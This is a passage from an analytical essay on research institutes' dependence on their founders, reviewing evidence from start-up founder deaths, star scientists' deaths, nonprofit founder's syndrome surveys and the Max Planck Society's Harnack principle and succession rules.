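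The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Rice Business reports that the chance of a major change fell by about 24%, while Knowledge at Wharton gives a figure of about 50%. The effect was stronger in recessions, when a firm might most need to change. Kim and Kim did not find a meaningful effect from the loss of people other than founders.

They suggest that founders can gather the resources needed to change direction. In an institute, this might mean persuading a donor to pay for a different project and a group leader to give up some staff. The result supports Stinchcombe's view that founding structures persist, and counts against the hope that a successor will bring renewal.

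The effect was weaker when the departed founder had more experience in the same industry, which suggests that such founders had themselves kept the firm from changing course. Many founders of research institutes have likewise spent their whole careers in one field. An institute that loses such a scientist may become less rigid than Kim and Kim's average result implies, or at least no more rigid than before.

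Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, linked census records of employers and employees and found that a founder's departure also significantly increased staff turnover. They again concentrated on premature deaths. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, although one might expect a founder to matter less as a company grows and hires managers. It was also stronger among employees who had worked with the founder longer or were of the same sex as the founder.

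Kim and Kim infer that employees' skills, relationships and habits come to fit the founder's over time. In a research institute, a colleague of fifteen years may have built a specialism around the founder's programme. The institute could then depend more on the founder to keep its staff as it ages, even as it acquires written rules and a proper budget. This is compatible with Haveman's finding that succession endangers young organizations most, because an older one can lose many people without closing.

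Stepping back can have a similar effect. *Retaining Employees When Startups Professionalize* examines what happens when founders hand decisions to dedicated managers. Employees early in their careers were particularly likely to leave afterwards, as were those at firms with few founders. The proposed reason is that employees lose the chance to learn from the founder and to influence decisions. If hiring an executive director means that junior researchers see less of the scientist they joined to work with, they might therefore leave. But they would gain if the director took over the budget meetings and the founder spent the time saved in the laboratory.

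### How far magazines and start-ups resemble research institutes

How closely a magazine editor resembles a scientific director depends on who produces the work. America had few professional writers before the 1820s, and magazines paid contributors little or nothing, so founding editors wrote much of the original material themselves. The *Atlantic Magazine* began paying contributors in late 1824, and a class of professional writers emerged over the following years. Editors could then concentrate on selecting and commissioning work, which is closer to what the director of an established institute does. Losing an editor was therefore probably less serious in 1850 than in 1800, and the figure of 1.74 is an average over both periods.

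Magazines could also close faster than institutes. They had to fill each issue on schedule, and many failed because readers did not pay for their subscriptions. An institute with a five-year grant or an endowment can keep paying salaries long after it has run out of ideas. Losing a scientific director should therefore lead to closure less often than losing an editor did, and more often to a decline in the quality of research.

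It is also unclear where an institute would fall on the scale of ideology. The magazine study scored scientific journals as weakly ideological, and an institute that studies proteins or stars might be too. An institute founded to avert a danger or promote a reform seems closer to the social reform magazines. But the sample has 640 religious magazines and only 128 devoted to social reform, so its findings about strongly ideological magazines are mainly about religious ones.

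Start-ups, like young institutes, are small and rely on the founder to raise money and recruit staff, but they differ from institutes in having owners, and investors who can dismiss a founder. Kim and Kim also counted moves to another industry or place, which are far more drastic than most changes of research direction. An institute can stay in the same building and discipline for thirty years while its scientists turn to entirely new questions, and it would count as unchanged by Kim and Kim's measure.

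## What sudden deaths of scientists and founders show

Unexpected deaths come close to an experiment on founder dependence that nobody can run, in which directors are removed from randomly chosen institutes. A car crash can kill the head of a thriving laboratory as easily as the head of a failing one, so studies of sudden deaths largely avoid the selection bias that affects studies of voluntary departures.

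The death has to be unexpected because a director who learns that an illness is terminal can train a deputy, finish papers and introduce donors to colleagues. Part of the effect of losing the director may then come before the death.

### The matched comparison

Even a death at random needs something to compare it with. A scientist's output usually rises and then falls over a career, so it might have dropped anyway. For each person or firm that lost someone, researchers therefore find a similar one that did not, give it the same date as an imaginary date of death, and compare the two changes:

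effect = (after − before, where someone died) − (after − before, where nobody died)

Suppose a group published ten papers a year before its leader died and seven a year afterwards, while a matched group whose leader lived went from ten to nine. The first group would probably have lost one paper a year anyway, so the estimated effect of the death is a loss of two papers a year. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the death, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups' output followed similar trends before the death.

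### What co-authors lost

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this method to American life scientists. They started with 10,349 who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or prizes, roughly the top 5% of the profession. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Obituaries usually gave the cause of death, and the economists dropped 136 scientists whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. On average, the remaining 112 died at 57 and had about 140 papers and 47 co-authors.

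The study followed 5,267 of these co-authors, all faculty at American medical schools. It matched 96% of them to someone who had a similar career age, publication record and history of collaboration, but whose star co-author lived. It measured output in papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

After the star's death, co-authors' output fell by about 8% compared with the matched scientists (95% range roughly 4% to 13%). Some of that fall was unavoidable because they could no longer start projects with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by about 5%. These effects are large given how loose the relationships were. The typical pair had written one paper together, and on average their last joint paper had appeared nine years before the death.

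The loss grew over time, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors took time to use up the star's last insights, and that many would not have felt the absence until they next applied for a grant. This gradual decline is more consistent with the loss of a leader's judgement than with Gouldner and Grusky's theory of disruption.

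Grief is unlikely to explain the loss, because the loss keeps growing. The economists also tested whether it came from teams being unable to replace a skilled member. If so, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than people who had written one paper with the star years earlier, but the differences were small and not statistically significant.

Another possible explanation was that stars had used their influence and connections to help their co-authors. The losses were not significantly greater when the star had sat on a grant review panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when the co-author was a former trainee, or when the star had linked many scientists who would not otherwise have been connected. The panel result is weak evidence because only about five of the 112 stars had recently sat on one. The economists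 acknowledged that they could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors.

The researchers favoured a third explanation, that co-authors had lost a source of ideas. The quarter of co-authors whose work was closest in subject to the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for the rest. Co-authors of the most cited stars also seemed to lose more, while the size of a star's grants made little difference. The results for subject closeness and citations are both near the edge of statistical significance, so they support this explanation without proving it.

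About 12% of the co-authors worked at the star's own institution, and they lost no more than co-authors elsewhere. This offers an institute only limited reassurance, because local colleagues lost the star's conversation and help in competing for laboratory space, while the institution may have done something to make up for the death. The sample also leaves out graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who never joined a medical faculty. They may be the people in a laboratory most affected by its founder's death, since the effect was strongest among young co-authors and was no longer detectable among those 25 years into their careers.

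### What happened to the dead scientist's field

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) counted papers by subject, because a study limited to co-authors cannot show what other scientists did. It used 452 deaths of eminent life scientists, of which 185 were sudden and most of the others followed a long illness.

The work of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, shows how the researchers defined a subfield. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. PubMed, the American index of medical research, has an algorithm that finds similar articles from their words and subject keywords. For this paper it returned 72, which made up one small subfield. The algorithm ignores who cites or works with whom, so papers by scientists with no ties to Herskowitz count equally.

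For comparison, the economists took ten other papers from the same journal and year, each from the laboratory of a star of similar age who was still alive, and built subfields around them in the same way. They repeated this for all the scientists' recent papers, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two sets followed similar paths until the deaths and then diverged.

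| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| By the star's past co-authors | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited | +38% | +17% to +61% |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | −3% | −9% to +4% |
| All authors | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |

The ranges come from the standard errors that Azoulay and colleagues report. The total could rise despite the steep fall among co-authors because co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers. But the total excludes whatever the star would have written, so it somewhat overstates how well the subfields did. NIH grants followed the same pattern as papers.

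Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's longtime rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but cited more recent research and drew on work from outside it. Their papers seldom overturned accepted ideas in the subfield.

It is less clear why they had waited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% for less cited stars. Few stars were in a position to keep outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and colleagues found only three of the 452 on NIH review panels in the five years before death, and three who edited journals. The earlier paper's figure of about five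 panel members among 112 stars is hard to reconcile with that count, but either number is too small to explain the result.

A star's friends may continue to discourage outsiders after the star dies. The influx of outsiders was smaller in subfields whose members shared methods closely or often wrote together, and was not visible where the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. These are correlations, since the deaths were not randomly distributed between close-knit and looser subfields, and several of the differences were not statistically significant.

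In the abstract of an earlier version, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that star scientists tend to keep their position "a bit too long". The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) likewise suggested that they may overstay their welcome. The evidence is mixed. The influx was largest where the star's work had been losing momentum, which fits the claim. But most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of older stars made little difference. If long tenure were the problem, one would expect the opposite. Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions in the published article. They point out that a dominant scientist may help a new field by getting people to share assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

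### How a group can lose while its field gains

In the two studies, the star's collaborators became less productive after the death, while outsiders brought new ideas to the star's subject. An institute built around one scientist consists largely of such collaborators, so its founder's death could weaken the institute but help research on the problem it was founded to solve. A donor who cares about the problem might then reasonably move the money elsewhere, though the institute's board would see the same events as a disaster.

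After a star scientist died, co-authors' total output fell by 5% to 8%, but their output in the star's subfields fell by about 21%. The samples and measures differ, so the figures can't be subtracted from each other, but the gap suggests that many co-authors moved to other subjects and kept publishing. An institute's staff could do the same after its founder died. Their research might stay nearly as good, but less of it would serve the founder's mission.

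The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done on something else. Nobody knows how valuable that other work would have been.

An institute might get some of the gain by appointing a director who had never worked with the founder, though neither study tested this. The results still give a board some reason to look outside the founder's circle, especially if the founder's work had been slowing down. A successor from inside might keep the group together better, but would probably also continue the programme that had kept outsiders away.

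### University departments that lost scientists or buildings

A university department has a director, a budget and a payroll, unlike a group of co-authors or a subfield. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares what happened to German departments when they lost scientists and when they lost buildings. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, mainly because they were Jewish or because of their politics, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department's research was going.

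When a department lost 10% of its scientific talent, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the decline persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others, because stars were important for attracting other successful scientists.

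A department that lost its star hired weaker people, who in turn attracted weaker colleagues, so one departure could lead to a lasting decline. Kim and Kim found that start-up employees leave after a founder's death. An institute that loses its founder may therefore have to replace more people than usual when good candidates have less reason to come.

German departments probably also found it unusually hard to recover, because the dismissals removed many of the scientists who might have filled the vacancies and few foreigners would have wanted to work under the Nazis. The comparison with buildings may be out of date for fields that now depend on expensive equipment. A particle physics group that lost its accelerator would be set back more than a chemistry department that lost some rooms in 1944.

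### Firms whose founder died

Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the data covered 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and an entrepreneur was anyone who had owned at least 10% of a firm at its founding. Small firms that lost an entrepreneur were more likely to close. Larger firms more often survived, but their sales fell by about 60% on average, and firms more than eight years old also suffered a large and lasting drop.

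*Do entrepreneurs matter*, an earlier study by Becker and Hvide, compared 341 firms whose majority owner died within ten years of founding with 341 similar firms. Two years after the death, the survival rate was about 20 percentage points lower than in the comparison firms. Sales fell by about 60% but employment by only about 17%, so judging these firms by staff size would miss most of the damage.

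An organization's survival two years after its founder's death can also be misleading. John Ilhan, who founded the mobile phone chain Crazy John's, died suddenly in October 2007. By the following year his widow had sold her 75% stake to Vodafone, and less than five years later Vodafone announced that it would close the stores.

Any sudden change of leader might cause such damage, even if the successor were just as able. To test this, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of hired ones. Both kinds of death suddenly leave a firm without a leader, but the founders' deaths did much more harm. This suggests that founders contributed something that hired managers did not, and it counts against the view that leaders make no difference.

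Inheritance may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of the damage. A founder's death passes a large share of the firm to heirs, who may disagree or want to sell, whereas a nonprofit institute has no shares to inherit. But Monash Business School reports a weaker effect for founders who had only supplied money, although their shares would also have gone to heirs. In Brazil, Medeiros (2021) found that losing a founder raised a start-up's chance of defaulting on its debts by 7 percentage points, mainly when the founder had also been a manager.

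The evidence does not show that founders can protect an organization by giving up daily management before they die. Even if their deaths are random, founders choose whether to keep managing, and those who had already handed over may have built firms that could run without them.

### Why a planned handover may turn out differently

A founder who retires can introduce the successor to donors, explain unfinished projects and stay available for advice. Sudden death prevents this, so these studies may overstate what an institute would lose in a planned succession. But a retired founder can also interfere, or discourage outsiders from trying a new approach just by being there. Because death ends that influence, retirement might bring less renewal than the study of subfields suggests.

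Deaths after a long illness provide a partial test of succession planning, because the scientist had time to choose successors. Azoulay and colleagues call this "intellectual estate planning". Their main results held for both sudden and anticipated deaths, so advance warning did not keep outsiders from entering the field. It may still have helped the scientist's own group, but *Superstar Extinction* cannot show whether it did, because it excluded every death that colleagues could have anticipated.

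Both studies also concern the life sciences, where many small groups work on narrow subjects. The 2019 article suggests that insiders are more likely to take over where research needs costly shared equipment, and that fields where people work alone may change leaders more easily. Outsiders might therefore find it easier to challenge an institute of philosophers or mathematicians than a medical laboratory, and the death of the institute's founder might create fewer new opportunities for them.

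Unlike a set of co-authors, an institute can also respond to a death by appointing a new director, spending reserves on recruitment or asking its host institution for help. None of these studies followed institutes through those decisions, so their percentages are not forecasts of how many institutes will close or how far their research will decline.

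## Surveys and interviews about nonprofit founders

Most founders leave their posts before they die, and their boards have time to prepare. Evidence about these planned handovers comes largely from surveys and interviews of people who run nonprofits. Much of it concerns founder's syndrome, the harm that founders supposedly cause by keeping too much control.

### What the syndrome describes

Popik's *Founder's Syndrome* traces the term to a 1983 news agency story about family businesses. Management consultant David T. Barry used it to describe a founder's belief that he alone could run the firm, which kept good managers away and could force a sale. By 1986, critics of the environmentalist David Brower were applying it to the organization he had created and could not let go of.

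Writers on nonprofits then broadened the meaning of "founder's syndrome". Henry Lewis, in an article distributed by NVC Network (2019), described a charity's "adolescence", when a group used to meeting around a kitchen table has to let strangers in and the founder resists losing control. Kislenko and Barr, in *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance*, list nine common signs, including high staff turnover and limited growth. Low pay or a shortage of donors could also cause those two problems.

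A critic writing in Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) found that the label "founder's syndrome" was used for four different complaints: that founders treat the organization as their own, cannot delegate, will not leave gracefully, and cling to their original vision. Lewis had claimed that exceptions were so rare that anyone who believed they were one was probably wrong. Many writers also counted denial as a symptom, which made it hard for founders to dispute the label without seeming to confirm it.

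The critic knew of only one study that had looked for evidence in nonprofits, a survey of Colorado nonprofits published in 2002 by Stephen Block and Steven Rosenberg that compared those led by founders with the rest. Of the founder-led nonprofits, 31% had term limits for board members, compared with 49% of the others, and 80% held board meetings at least quarterly, compared with 87%. Founder-led organizations were also more likely to name the executive director as the most influential person at board meetings.

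Other answers favoured the founders. Their organizations were more likely to have reviewed the mission in the past year, to get full participation at board meetings, and to send out the agenda in advance. Block and Rosenberg saw "considerable truth" in some of the stories about founder's syndrome, while the critic called the results inconclusive. The critic's reading is better because founder-led organizations had smaller budgets, and a small charity that struggles to find volunteers may not have term limits, whoever leads it. The reported comparisons also cover how boards worked, not whether the organizations did worse as a result.

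### Is the founder to blame, or the board?

The critic accepted that all four kinds of behaviour can do harm, but denied that only founders behave in these ways. Lawrence Small, who headed the Smithsonian Institution during its crisis in the mid-2000s, had not founded it, but by most accounts he was imperious from the day he arrived. *When Founder’s Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (2021) describes another charismatic leader who was not a founder. His board saw no need to check his power because he had made the organization grow.

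One critic blamed founders' management failures on poor governance, because a board can hire people with the skills its founder lacks and put financial controls in place. The critic thought the board of the Central Asia Institute should have done this for its founder, Greg Mortenson, who had to repay $1 million after allegations of financial irregularity. The critic thought the evidence suggested that Mortenson was a poor manager and not a criminal.

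But founders often pick their own boards, and the critic conceded that such boards may defer to them too much. The two explanations therefore overlap, although they call for different remedies. If the board is at fault, removing the founder will leave the next director just as poorly supervised.

The critic worried most about arguments over direction, because colleagues who diagnose founder's syndrome can stop listening to the person who conceived the mission. Research institutes seem especially exposed to this risk, since the label doesn't help colleagues decide whether a scientist who has worked on one unfashionable problem for twenty years is stubborn or right.

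### The Bridgespan study

The Bridgespan Group, an American consultancy for nonprofits, studied founder successions in *Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018). The researchers started with 20,563 nonprofits founded after 1975 with revenue above $3 million, excluding hospitals and higher education. In a random sample of 2,000, they used tax filings and other public information to identify 106 founder successions between 2009 and 2015. An email survey of board members and nonprofit leaders added 202 more. The researchers also interviewed 49 people at 31 organizations, including the founder, the successor and the board chair at five of them.

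In the survey, 45% of departing founders kept some role, 31% left completely and on good terms, and boards forced out the other 24%. The most common roles were a board seat (13%) and paid advisory work (12%). Among respondents whose founder had stayed in some role, 75% thought the benefits justified the complexity. Nearly half of those whose founder had not stayed thought the transition would have gone better if the founder had kept a role.

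Results were best when the founder stayed and an insider took over. Tuomala and colleagues also studied chief executives who had served more than ten years but had not founded the organization.

| Measure of success | Founder stayed, insider took over | All other founder successions | Long-serving non-founder stayed | Long-serving non-founder left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% | 39% | 24% |
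| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% | 80% | 64% |
| Respondents called the transition successful | 88% | 69% | 87% | 67% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of keeping the founder. The best-performing group differs from the rest in two ways, and Tuomala and colleagues found that internal successors were far less likely to fail in their first three years. An organization with a capable deputy and a founder on good terms with the board was probably already in better shape.

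The comparison group also includes every succession in which a board forced the founder out, and these were the least likely to succeed. If they made up 30% of the group and respondents called 40% of them successful, the group's other successions would have a success rate of about 81%, and the gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to seven.

The eight-point differences in revenue and tenure could also be due to chance. They seem to come from the 106 successions in the tax sample, and even if these split evenly between the two groups, each difference would have a standard error of nine or ten points. The difference in respondents' own verdicts is probably too large to be chance, but those verdicts are the measure most open to wishful thinking. The results for long-serving non-founders are somewhat firmer, with gaps of 15 and 16 points on 161 successions. So if keeping a former leader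 does help, the benefit is not confined to founders.

### What an extended role requires

Tuomala and colleagues attached four conditions to their advice. The founder must be able and willing to stay involved, and must accept a different role and want the successor to succeed. The board must see clear value in the arrangement, and the successor must be willing to work with the founder. It is hard to judge beforehand whether a founder wants the successor to succeed, since few founders would admit to a board that they didn't.

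Founders who stay involved after stepping down should have a narrow role. Respondents found them most useful in fundraising, where 87% reported a positive effect. Mentoring the new director worked better when the founder stayed on staff (80%) than when the founder sat on the board (58%). For setting strategy, 74% reported a benefit from founders on the board, but only 36% from founders on staff. A scientist who gives up the directorship and keeps a laboratory is in the staff member's position, so the 36% figure suggests that this scientist should not go on directing everyone's research. That figure may rest on few answers, because only about 10% of founders stayed on staff.

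Right To Play, a children's charity in Toronto, shows how much work it can take to keep a founder in a role after a successor takes over. Its founder, the Olympic speed skater Johann Koss, wanted to stop running daily operations but stay involved. A corporate expert told the board that the plan was doomed. Koss and his successor, Kevin Frey, signed an agreement that gave Frey authority over the staff, while Koss joined the board, kept up relations with funders and helped with strategy. Any disagreement between them would go to the board chair, then to a committee and finally to the full board.

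Koss and his successor never had to take a dispute to the board, but the staff still found the arrangement confusing. People brought problems to Koss when he came into the office, and he slipped back into his old job. When the charity moved, the two men had adjoining offices until Koss gave his up. The board paid for a coach to work with both of them over six months. A small institute might not be able to afford a coach, or its chair might not have time to settle disputes.

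### The case for a clean break

The usual advice to boards is that the founder should leave completely. A successor then starts with clear authority, and staff can't appeal to the founder over the successor's decisions. The board can also choose from more candidates, since some good ones will refuse to work beside a founder. Older founders may want to retire fully, and younger ones may be exhausted.

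Barr and Kislenko (2025) also favor a clean break in *Good Governance and Leadership in Founder-led Organizations*, a guide for Canadian charities. They write that in the most successful transitions, the founder answers the new leader's questions at the outset but holds no formal role, not even a board seat. They want founders to give three to five years' notice and to hand over their outside relationships before leaving. Founders would therefore do much of what Bridgespan recommends for after the departure while they are still in charge.

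Kislenko interviewed 34 founders and board members at 21 organizations. Founders still led all 21, so the interviews include no completed successions to compare and cannot settle the disagreement with the Bridgespan article. Barr and Kislenko list that article as further reading but do not explain why they reached a different conclusion.

### Japanese nonprofits after a succession

A Japanese survey came closer to testing whether a founder's continuing influence does harm. Yokoyama, Komuro and Yamamoto (2023, *Founder’s Syndrome in NPO Business Succession*) studied nonprofits across the country that had already changed leaders. The survey produced 547 valid responses, according to Tsuda (2025, *Exploring Succession Management in Nonprofit Organizations*). Nonprofits whose founders retained more influence tended to do worse on measures of success that included whether revenue, staff numbers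 and motivation had risen and whether the mission had grown stronger.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Bridgespan's. Bridgespan recorded whether the founder had a role. Tsuda, Komuro and Yokoyama describe an analysis that measured the founder's influence and controlled separately for whether the founder was still there. A founder who visits every two months as an adviser has little influence despite having a role, and a retired founder can still have influence if every donor calls them. Both results could be right if a limited role helps the organization but unlimited influence harms it. Causation may also run the other way, because staff in a struggling organization have more reason to ask the founder for help, or to blame the founder afterwards.

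The Japanese researchers have given conflicting accounts of what softens the effect. Yokoyama and colleagues reported in 2023 that dividing work more clearly among the staff softened it. But Yokoyama and Togo (2024) wrote in *Conditions for Eliminating or Mitigating Founder’s Syndrome in Nonprofit Organizations* that the 2023 analysis had found no significant results for management structure or the board. They turned to a case study of one nonprofit that had passed from a charismatic leader to a successor. Although its revenue had shrunk, they counted it as a success, partly because current staff thought the organization worked better than before. Tsuda's final report on the project nevertheless presents both division of labour and a supportive board as remedies, which are sensible ideas but only weakly supported by the survey.

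### Kislenko's interviews

Interviews can reveal things that questionnaires miss, such as how a founder keeps information from the board. *Dismantling founder's syndrome* (Kislenko, 2022) draws on interviews with founders and employees in 16 countries. It describes a "founder pedestal", in which loyal early colleagues hold senior posts and decide what the board and funders hear. One employee discovered this only when somebody sent the board a document it was not supposed to see, which infuriated the founder.

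Kislenko limits founder's syndrome to founders who want control at all costs, and says that many founders do not have it. Her version is more careful than Lewis's, but it makes some of her conclusions true almost by definition, because a founder who wants control at all costs will resist a successor. She also treats a grand and unattainable mission as a warning sign. Many honest research institutes would show this sign, because nobody can promise a date for understanding cancer or consciousness.

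Half the founders in the later Canadian study, ten or eleven people, showed signs of the syndrome. The researchers recruited founders through the network of Imagine Canada, a body that supports charities, and made the diagnosis themselves, so the study cannot show how common the syndrome is. The more useful finding, which Kislenko called the biggest in Carleton University's *Real-Life “Succession”* (2025), was that board members often did not know their duties.

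The legal structure can also leave a board powerless. Gail O'Brien, who wrote a foreword to the guide, became chair of one organization and then discovered that the founder was its only legal member, so the board lacked its proper authority. Changing this took two years of legal advice and negotiation. An assessment of an institute's dependence on its founder should therefore include a reading of its bylaws as well as interviews with its board.

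### Who answers and who asks

People who took part in a succession have reasons to judge it kindly or harshly. A board chair who arranged a role for the founder will want to believe it worked, and a successor may blame the founder for problems that came later. Failed organizations rarely answer questionnaires, so these surveys also suffer from survivorship bias. Some surviving organizations have no succession to report. In a 2019 government survey cited by Matsumoto (2025) in *NPO代表者白書*, about 60% of Japanese nonprofits still had their first leader.

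The people who conducted these surveys and interviews may also benefit from the advice they give. Bridgespan sells advice on leadership, and by 2018 it had worked on more than 35 projects to help organizations develop future leaders. Its findings favour an extended role for founders, which creates work for consultants because it needs more planning and coaching than a clean break. Imagine Canada, where Barr is an adviser, accredits charities against a set of governance standards, and the guide recommends those standards throughout. These interests do not make the advice wrong, but they are reasons to want confirmation from independent researchers.

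Surveys are more reliable on plain facts, such as what role a founder took or whether a succession plan exists, than on what caused a success. Barr and Kislenko cite recent research in which only 11% of Canadian charities had a well-defined succession plan, while 21% were developing one and 26% dealt with succession less formally. Charities are more likely to exaggerate their preparations than to understate them, so the share with a usable plan is probably lower than 11%.

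## Institutes designed to end or change when their director leaves

Few of the Canadian charities had a usable succession plan, but the Max Planck Society starts one for every director. About three years before a director retires, the society's president writes to ask the institute what should become of the post, and the institute may recommend closing the department. This practice fits the Harnack principle, a German tradition of building a research institute around one outstanding scientist.

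### Where the Harnack principle came from

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which began in 1911, ran research institutes outside the universities. Its first president was the theologian Adolf von Harnack, its founding members included industrialists, and the Kaiser was its patron. The first institutes moved into their own buildings in October 1912, according to the Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*.

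The wording that people quote came much later, in 1928, when Harnack told a general meeting that the director mattered so much that one could say the society "chooses a director and builds an institute around him". Laitko's *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen* (2015) shows how others put the idea more strongly. Friedrich Glum, the society's general director, wrote in 1930 that Harnack wanted to find the outstanding man first and only then build the institute. In 1932 the physicist Max Planck, Harnack's successor as president, called the director the "soul of the institute". The label "Harnack principle" came later still, and in 1989 the historian Rudolf Vierhaus proposed dropping it because nobody could define it strictly.

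The Max Planck Society took over from the Kaiser Wilhelm Society after the Second World War and kept the principle. However, Reimar Lüst, who became its president in 1972, counted only a few "pure" cases in which either society had founded an institute for a particular scientist without defining its field. His examples were Albert Einstein in physics, Hermann Heimpel in history and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker at Starnberg. Usually committees discussed a promising field first and went ahead only if they could find an outstanding scientist to lead the work.

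Laitko explains why an organization that builds on individual scientists should also be willing to close research groups. A university has to teach physics every year, whether or not first-rate physicists are available, but a research society can dissolve a string theory group if no leading theorist will run it. He adds that building on individuals is risky because no scientist can fully replace another. Glum had also argued that once a new field was mature enough to teach, it should move to the universities. Peter Gruss, the society's president in 2010, said that it closed every department when the director retired, and that he saw these retirements more as an opportunity than a problem.

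### From the president's letter to the new appointment

A director's appointment comes with a promise of resources until retirement, usually 20 to 30 years later, so by the time the president's letter arrives, most of the staff have never worked there under another director.

Under the Max Planck Society's rules for appointments, *Regeln zum Berufungsverfahren* (2000), the institute submits a costed plan for a new director, something smaller such as an independent junior group, or closure of the department. If it wants a new director, it must say whether that person would open a new field or continue the old one. Continuing unchanged needs special justification, whereas in most organizations the people who want change have to justify it.

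The plan then goes to one of three Sections, groups of the society's scientists who prepare the Senate's decisions on appointments and closures. The Section must consider alternatives to the institute's proposal. If it supports a new appointment, it should base its choice on a worldwide survey of candidates, and it must give its reasons if the institute put forward only one name. These rules make it harder for a retiring director to install a favourite deputy, though an insider can still be appointed.

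Today a department closes when its director retires and "generally" reopens under a new director, who builds it afresh, according to the Max Planck Society's *Director at Max Planck*. Departments therefore close routinely, but whole institutes rarely do. The historian of science Jürgen Renn led a department at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin from 1994 to 2023. The institute's *Closure of the Department "Structural Changes in Systems of Knowledge"* (2025) reports that his department closed on 31 December 2024, while the institute continued.

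The Max Planck Society has twice changed the subject of the institute it founded for Heimpel in Göttingen. The society's Senate approved it in 1955 as an institute for history, and two historians took over when Heimpel retired in 1971. In 1996 the society's president proposed closing it to save money, although he had no complaint about its quality, and an international campaign rescued it. The next two directors were both due to retire in 2004. After several failed attempts to appoint successors, the society closed the history programmes in 2006, renamed the institute and changed its subject to multi-religious and multi-ethnic societies. More recently, three director posts fell vacant and the society changed the subject again, to social inequality, conflict and the transformation of democracy. The sociologist Steffen Mau was the first appointment, according to the society's *Expanding research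 on inequality and conflict*.

### Several directors in place of one

In 1964 the Max Planck Society wrote joint leadership into its statutes. Heads of department became directors of equal rank and took turns managing their institute. Adolf Butenandt, then the society's president, said that the "one-man institute" had made the Kaiser Wilhelm Society great but that modern research increasingly required shared leadership.

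The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology could lose its intended founder before it opened because its plan gave scientific authority to several people. The zoologist Theodor Boveri planned the institute with five departments, then withdrew in May 1913, mainly because of ill health. It opened in 1916 under Carl Correns, a shy man who disliked administration and was glad to let the five department heads run independent programmes.

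If directors serve for 24 years, an institute with one director loses all its scientific leadership every 24 years. With four directors whose retirements are evenly spaced, it loses a quarter every six years, and the remaining three can recruit the next director and reassure the staff. The rules of 2000 reflect this difference by requiring the Sections to consider alternatives especially carefully when an institute has only one or two directors.

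The managing director can also change while all the directors remain at the institute. In June 2026, Stuart Parkin handed over the role at the Max Planck Institute of Microstructure Physics in Halle to Xinliang Feng but kept his own department, according to the institute's *A change of Managing Director*. In Weber's terms, the authority already belongs to the office, so a successor does not have to inherit it from a person.

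Shared leadership still leaves each department dependent on one scientist, and it can also cause new problems. The two departments in Göttingen fought for years over a small number of posts, and the directors' simultaneous retirements in 2004 removed the continuity that a second director should have provided.

### The power of directors over their staff

Colleagues of equal rank do little to limit what a director can do inside a department. *Uncovered* (2025), part of a joint investigation by the German broadcaster DW and the magazine Der Spiegel, linked abuses at the institutes to the freedom the Harnack principle gives directors. Reporters interviewed more than 30 scientists, and over half described experiencing or witnessing misconduct by senior staff, often directors. One former doctoral researcher alleged that his superior had threatened to withhold contract extensions, which researchers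 from outside Europe needed to stay in the country.

Interviews like these cannot show how common abuse is. In a survey the society commissioned in 2019, which is better evidence, nearly one in five respondents said they had experienced bullying at the institutes. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Audit wrote that the society "does not have a proper supervisory body". PostdocNet (2025), which represents the society's roughly 3,000 postdoctoral researchers, called power abuse a systemic problem across academia and pointed to very short contracts as one source of stress.

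After the 2019 survey, the Max Planck Society introduced a code of conduct and a unit to investigate complaints. It says it keeps complainants' identities confidential. It also took Der Spiegel to court. According to the society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL's appeal* (2026), Munich's Higher Regional Court found in December 2025 that the magazine had made false factual claims about the handling of two complaints, and Der Spiegel corrected its article. The ruling weakens the case against the complaints procedure but does not affect the survey or the auditors' criticism.

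When an institute depends on one scientist, that person may choose junior researchers' topics, renew their contracts and write their references. A second or third director could give these researchers someone else to turn to, but only if directors are willing to act against their equals. One complainant told DW that the investigations unit had planned to forward his report to his institute's managing director.

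### Starnberg, 1968 to 1981

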